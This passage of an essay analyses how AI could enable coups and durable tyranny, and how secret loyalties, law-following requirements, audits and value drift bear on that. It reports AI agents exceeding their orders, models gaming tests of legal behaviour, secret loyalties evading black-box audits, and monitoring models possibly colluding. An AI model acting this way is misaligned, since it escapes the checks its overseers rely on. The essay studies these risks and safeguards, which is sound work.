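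The agents in the July incident went much further with their task than anyone had allowed, rather than refusing it. This would be a serious problem for a ruler too, because an enforcement system told to prevent protests might cut off a city's electricity or arrest the ruler's own ministers if doing so improved its results. But the July test is a poor guide to how often agents would exceed their orders in other work, because it measured hacking skill and so encouraged them to break into things. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a leading company still has trouble making its AI systems obey reliably. It also shows that testers can sometimes find the problem before release. Solving the problem might make AI systems safer for the public and also more useful to a dictator.

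A ruler might accept a system too unreliable for any company to sell, since human soldiers are unreliable too. He would care more about whether many machines would fail together. Suppose he has 10,000 robots and each has a 1% chance of disobeying a given order. If they fail independently, about 100 disobey and the other 9,900 can contain them. But if they all run the same model, they may all respond to the order in the same way, in which case there is a 1% chance that the whole force disobeys at once. If he gives 50 such orders and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the whole force disobeys at least once is about 40%.

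He could reduce this danger by using simpler machines, which are too limited to have plans of their own. But simple machines need more people to direct them, and those people can refuse. He could also have several different models monitor one another, but he would then need to know that they were not colluding.

### Safeguards on AI loyalty

Developers could design AI agents to obey the law even when the person in charge orders them to break it, much as a soldier can refuse an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this and contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their masters whether or not an order is legal. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with state power. Supporters are still cautious about the idea, and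 *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls law-following agents only a "plausibly desirable" technology.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects on technical grounds that training can make an AI system's illegal acts rarer but cannot rule them out. Programmers can make certain actions impossible in an ordinary program, but an advanced AI system learns its behaviour in training, and nobody can reduce that behaviour to fixed rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that an agent may learn to score well on tests of legal behaviour without treating the law as binding. It quotes a thought experiment in which somebody gives an AI system all the world's laws and financial data and tells it to maximise profit legally. The system would probably find loopholes that no human could understand. An AI system told to maximise a president's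 power legally might find similar loopholes in a constitution.

The law may also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people. Some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when millions of fast AI agents do them together, and legal ideas such as intent don't apply easily to a machine. Some steps towards a coup also don't break the law. Forethought gives the example of building secret loyalties into a model, which may be legal and so needs its own prohibition.

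The hardest cases arise when the law is unclear, as in a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts each claim to be right. Forethought considers several ways to instruct an AI system for such cases:

- It could follow what the authors of its rules intended. The authors might then become the real rulers, because nobody else can be sure what they had in mind.
- It could defer to a committee or court. But if every robot obeyed the committee without question, the committee could stage a coup. People would not obey a supreme court that suddenly claimed all the powers of government.
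- It could interpret the rules for itself, which would leave enormous decisions to a machine that might take a loophole literally.

In a variant of the second approach, the system would predict what the committee would decide if its members were sane and acting in good faith. Forethought does not choose among these approaches, but it recommends testing AI systems in advance on as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones. Such testing is sensible, but a leader planning a coup would look for a case that nobody had tested.

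*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment on whether audits can detect secret loyalty in AI models. Models of three sizes were trained to favour a hidden master, then tested with black-box methods, which question a model without inspecting its inner workings. The auditors had five levels of access and information. They did better once they knew who the master might be, but still missed most of the loyalties. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples that had taught the model its loyalty.

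This result is useful but incomplete, because a company's head could give the auditors a clean copy of the data. They would also need proof of which data the company had actually used. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors see a model's internals, its training code and the record of changes to that code. Different teams should control different stages of development, so that no single executive can tamper with all of them. The company should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that was there from the start. A ruler who buys his robots from someone else has the same problem, since he cannot easily tell whether they serve him or their manufacturer.

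Another safeguard is to buy military AI from several independent companies, so that one company's hidden loyalties cannot corrupt the whole force. The companies must also use different AI systems to design their products, or a single compromised system could corrupt them all. The benefit depends on whether the loyal machines would resist a coup. Suppose each of five suppliers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, and each provides a fifth of the force. If a coup requires three compromised suppliers, the risk is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. But if a fifth of the force is enough because the other machines stand by, the risk rises to 41%, the chance that at least one of the five suppliers is compromised. Past coups have succeeded with small forces, so somebody has to make sure the other suppliers' machines would intervene.

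Limits on command apply the same principle to the people who give the orders. Robots could remain divided among many officers, so that a general would have to persuade his subordinates before he could use a large number of them. Alternatively, every major order to a large group of robots could require approval from several people, and a court could have the power to veto it. Forethought also raises the possibility of forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to put down a domestic uprising. That rule would preserve the kind of refusal that stopped the Soviet plotters. The weapons could also have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI system's judgement. The switch would need protection, because a foreign enemy who took control of it could disarm the country.

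### Could a leader remove them?

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might also be powerful enough to abolish all these safeguards first. Forethought acknowledges this risk but gives several replies. Some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent, such as a supplier's terms of service or oversight by a legislature. Others will be harder to abolish if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat would still stop opportunists. Even powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards now, since none of them knows who will be in a position to abuse AI later.

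A dispute in February 2026 tested the first reply. The US Defense Department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, and in March Anthropic went to court. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could look for another supplier. A company's terms therefore protect the public well only if every capable supplier insists on similar ones, or if the legislature makes them law.

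Forethought's stronger argument is about opportunists: a president who would never order engineers to build him a private army might still use one that already obeyed him. If command of the robots is divided among many officers from the start, he has to take visible steps to unite it, and each step gives officers, judges and legislators a chance to object.

Officers' and officials' objections count only while the government still needs these people. Once machines have replaced most of them, a leader can change the rules with far fewer people's help. The last people a cautious government should replace are therefore those who approve the use of force at home, control the off-switch and sign changes to the robots' instructions, even if a machine could do their work faster.

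## Could such an order last?

Loyal machines would protect a ruler from mutiny, but regimes have also fallen to foreign armies, new ideas and the deaths of their leaders. A singleton under total enclosure would have no foreign rivals, and an AI system at its head would not age. The singleton could still change from within if the AI systems running it came to pursue different goals.

### Why past regimes ended

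*AGI and Lock-in* describes four causes of past instability, of which foreign intervention is the most obvious. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquest. Foreigners can also change a regime without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

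New technology changes what people value and whose ideas spread. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Some regimes fall to rebels at home, either because soldiers and police join the rebels or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat them. Loyal machines would prevent the first kind of rebellion, and a large enough advantage in numbers and weapons would prevent the second.

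Leaders also grow old and die. The paper cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The effect is probably so small because many dictators lose power in other ways first. If machines ended coups and revolts, old age would be one of the few things that could still remove human rulers, and preventing it might add far more than four years to their rule.

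### Succession and the outside world

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. If by accident, future rulers could learn from history and last much longer. In excerpts posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he explained why he considered succession the key to a regime's survival. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In both countries, the new leaders had risen within the system but ran it differently.

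Rival countries make it harder for a regime to raise loyal successors. The regime could try to hide from them that people elsewhere are richer and freer, but it would then cut itself off from foreign science and business and might fall dangerously behind. If it lets its most capable officials study the outside world, they may lose faith in the regime, and they are the people most likely to take it over.

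A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer country to hide from its people and no rival to keep up with. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helped a regime with succession. In another excerpt on Econlib, he suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to sceptical thoughts. AI would solve the succession problem more directly, since a dying ruler could leave an AI system in charge with orders to change nothing.

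North Korea does not fit the argument well. Power has passed from father to son twice, the regime has kept most of its people isolated, and the country has fallen far behind South Korea. Yet the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years, slightly longer than the Communists ruled Russia. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support help explain this. A regime can apparently survive falling behind for decades if nobody dares to invade it.

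### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate depends heavily on how many countries there are. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. Bostrom's case for a singleton is that a divided world may fail to prevent catastrophes. Caplan replied to such arguments in a post on Econlib (2008), warning that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. (He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.)

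80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by Stephen Clare, gives a rough estimate for about the next century. It multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes it possible for a ruler to entrench a regime indefinitely,
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries to do so, and
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is about 0.3% for one century. If the risk were the same in each of the next ten centuries, the period Caplan's 5% covers, it would add up to about 3%.

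Clare's second guess seems too low. His profile describes Chinese emperors who drank immortality elixirs, and Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young people in the hope of living longer. If a ruler could make his regime permanent, somebody would probably try. Raising that guess to 90% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of about 1.1%. The third guess is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be too low if the would-be ruler had already cut everyone else off from chips and weapons.

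Both estimates are about tyrannies. A democratic federation or a discreet machine enforcer might last just as long, but neither estimate would include it.

### Decades and millennia

An order that is very likely to last 50 years may have almost no chance of lasting a thousand. If it has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 50 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
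|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | About 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 99% | About 0.005% |
| 0.000001% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

History provides evidence only about the first column. Levitsky and Way (2022) found that revolutionary regimes generally lasted longer than other authoritarian regimes over a 60-year period. Such data can show which kinds of dictatorship are durable by ordinary standards, but not that any regime has a yearly risk of collapse as low as 0.001%. To be 95% confident of that from observation alone, a historian would need about 300,000 combined years of rule by regimes of that kind without a collapse. Observing 200 countries for 75 years provides only 15,000 years.

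History is also weak evidence that such an order would eventually fall. No past regime lasted for millennia, but all of them had neighbours, mortal leaders and human soldiers, and this order would have none of these.

The yearly risk of collapse might also fall over time. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a ruler could start with an institution stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to make it last for centuries. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the order has about an 82% chance of never collapsing. If the risk stays at 1%, the order will almost certainly collapse within a thousand years. The early decades would therefore be the best time to stop it.

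Rulers would have a selfish reason to start this process. If AI makes wars and shifts of power happen ten times faster, a ruler who only wants to hold office for 40 years will face as much upheaval as earlier rulers would have faced in 400. Once he has made his government stable enough to last those 40 years, he may have built much of what a permanent order would need.

An order could also do permanent damage even if it eventually ended. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if it does not last for millions of years. If humanity still has all its potential when the dystopia ends, Ord calls it a dark age instead.

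### Keeping a goal for a million years

The argument that an order could last for millennia is based on engineering rather than history, and for some time it lacked detail. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own essay series about AI and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, which grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel, makes the argument in much more detail.

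The argument assumes that AI can replace people at every task, that someone can make it reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that an institution is already dominant. It concerns only whether such an institution could last, not whether anyone is likely to build one.

The institution first has to store its goal without loss. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed the goal at length with the founders could answer such questions. So could a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, if anyone learns to make one.

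Such a mind would be a very large file, and computers can preserve files almost perfectly through error correction. The simplest method keeps several copies of every digit and uses the value that most copies share. Each additional copy makes a wrong majority much less likely. Errors in running the system are also manageable, because the number of backup processors needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion would only double the number of backup processors per step. Keeping the data in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

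Next, the institution needs AI systems that act on the stored goal. Nobody can yet guarantee this even for current systems, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies. It would need only human-level systems. It could also ban competing systems that were harder to control, which would give it time to check its own with slow and expensive methods. And its systems would not need to share the founders' values exactly. A founder might prefer a machine that shared most of his values to a long line of human heirs, because the machine would never have to hand over power again.

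Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will end human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a rate that would give civilisation only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly because dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, which machines running on nuclear power would not need. The institution could guard against human opponents by watching for the few activities that might threaten it. The authors' main doubt is about cybersecurity, since one successful hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

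Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain that AI systems would keep acting on the goal, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident about the stability of an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop all progress. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation interferes, and put the chance at 20% or more.

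### Drift that affects every copy

Error correction preserves the original file, but the systems that use it must keep learning. Learning may cause value drift, which is a gradual change in the goals that an institution or AI system actually pursues. If an AI system's goal were a separate part of its software, new knowledge might not change it. But an AI's values may be like people's, which seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so that learning can change them.

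*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to limit drift by frequently resetting systems to an earlier, well-tested state. If a system needed long experience, as a researcher would, copies that had spent less time on the subject would supervise it and have to approve every new design. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies and follow the majority.

A majority vote works very well against random errors. Suppose five copies each have an independent 1% chance of making the wrong decision. The chance that at least three of them do so is

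10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 decisions. With nine copies it would be about once in 80 million.

But copies of the same system, trained on the same data, are likely to share weaknesses. Suppose each copy still errs 1% of the time, but in a tenth of those cases all the copies err together. The majority is now wrong about once in 1,000 decisions, and adding more copies hardly helps. If the institution makes one decision a year that could ruin it, its chance of surviving 1,000 years falls from 99% to about 37%.

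Besides voting, the authors suggest giving the copies different summaries of the facts, with the arguments in different orders, and letting some of the copies criticise the summaries. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. Supervisors could also use tools that reveal a system's internal reasoning, so that they notice a change in its goals without hearing the argument that caused it. These measures should expose some shared errors, but if an error affects every copy regardless of how the facts are presented, only the supervisors' tools could catch it.

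Testing has a similar gap. A system could behave well in every test and badly only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise. The paper proposes closely supervising a system whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested. That may work for a single strange message, but it is less convincing for a slow change in circumstances, because each day looks much like the one before.

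Another objection is that competition changes values even if every AI system starts out loyal. Offices that win more resources will run more copies of their AI systems, and after thousands of years the most common systems may be those best at winning resources. Bostrom worried about this kind of evolution in a divided world, but it could also happen inside a singleton. Resetting every system would remove inherited changes, as long as the office in charge of resets had not changed too.

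### Goals that stop making sense

Even if a system's goal never changes, new circumstances can make it unclear what the goal requires. Suppose an institution has to preserve democracy, and people learn to copy their minds onto computers. One voter makes a thousand copies of herself. Giving each copy a vote would let rich people buy elections by making more copies, but refusing would deny the vote to people who are just as intelligent as everyone else. The founders never considered the question, so neither answer clearly departs from their goal.

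*AGI and Lock-in* suggests asking the stored minds to judge such cases, and gives three signs that the judges may have drifted. Their verdict might plainly contradict the original rules. A less-informed version of the same judge, given an honest summary, might be sure that the verdict broke a rule the founders never wanted broken. Or the verdict might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the arguments were presented. If the judges cannot agree, the institution could choose an imperfect option that is certainly not a disaster, and avoid the question in future.

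Compromising could keep the institution in power, but it doesn't guarantee that the founders' goal survives. After many compromises, the institution might enforce rules that its founders would not recognise. It might also face a dilemma in which every option, including waiting, is dangerous.

A cautious institution could avoid new dilemmas by preventing new ideas, for example by banning some kinds of philosophy or stopping technological progress altogether. It could stagnate completely and still rule the Earth for millions of years, but in one to two billion years the ageing Sun will kill all complex life. To last longer, it would have to develop the technology to leave, or at least to live without the conditions that life now depends on.

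Under total enclosure, stagnation would mean giving up the self-improving AI that put the holder of power ahead. But to keep improving its AI, the holder has to repeatedly hand power to new systems, any of which might be disloyal. Stopping looks safer for a holder with no rivals, though it must then make sure that nobody else ever builds a better system. A holder that stopped while other countries still had AI laboratories would give up its lead.

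### Quarrels and second thoughts at the top

If a committee controls the institution, its members may quarrel over its goal before they have agreed on permanent instructions, and machines that execute a goal perfectly cannot settle that quarrel. Dictators face a similar problem with their inner circles. *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* argues that a dictator is less vulnerable to conspiracies and coups if he credibly shares power with his ruling clique. A political party can make his promise to share power credible if the party controls who gets important posts and everyone expects it to last.

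Automation could make a dictator's promises to his allies harder to believe, because with a loyal machine army he would no longer need their support. Allies who saw this coming would have a strong reason to act before the army was ready.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the members could together design an AI system that represents all their interests and give it enough military power to enforce their compromise. The members would then no longer have to trust each other, but they would have to trust the system and the people who built it. They would also have to agree on its instructions while each could still walk away. If the compromise proved ambiguous, they might resume their old quarrel as a dispute about what the system should do.

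A single ruler would have no co-rulers to quarrel with, but he could change his mind while the institution still obeyed him. If he lived for centuries, age or experience might change his values, and he could relax his rule or make it harsher. Keeping the power to change the institution would also be risky, because anyone who deceived or impersonated him could use it. If he gave up that power, he could never correct a mistake. The paper accepts that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change.

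If there are moral truths that any careful thinker can discover, reflection might also lead institutions with very different goals to act in much the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that, in that case, institutions that keep investigating moral questions could last for millions of years but could preserve only some starting values, not just any values they started with. An institution could still preserve its original values by refusing to investigate, and a tyrant who feared what he might learn would have the strongest reason to refuse.
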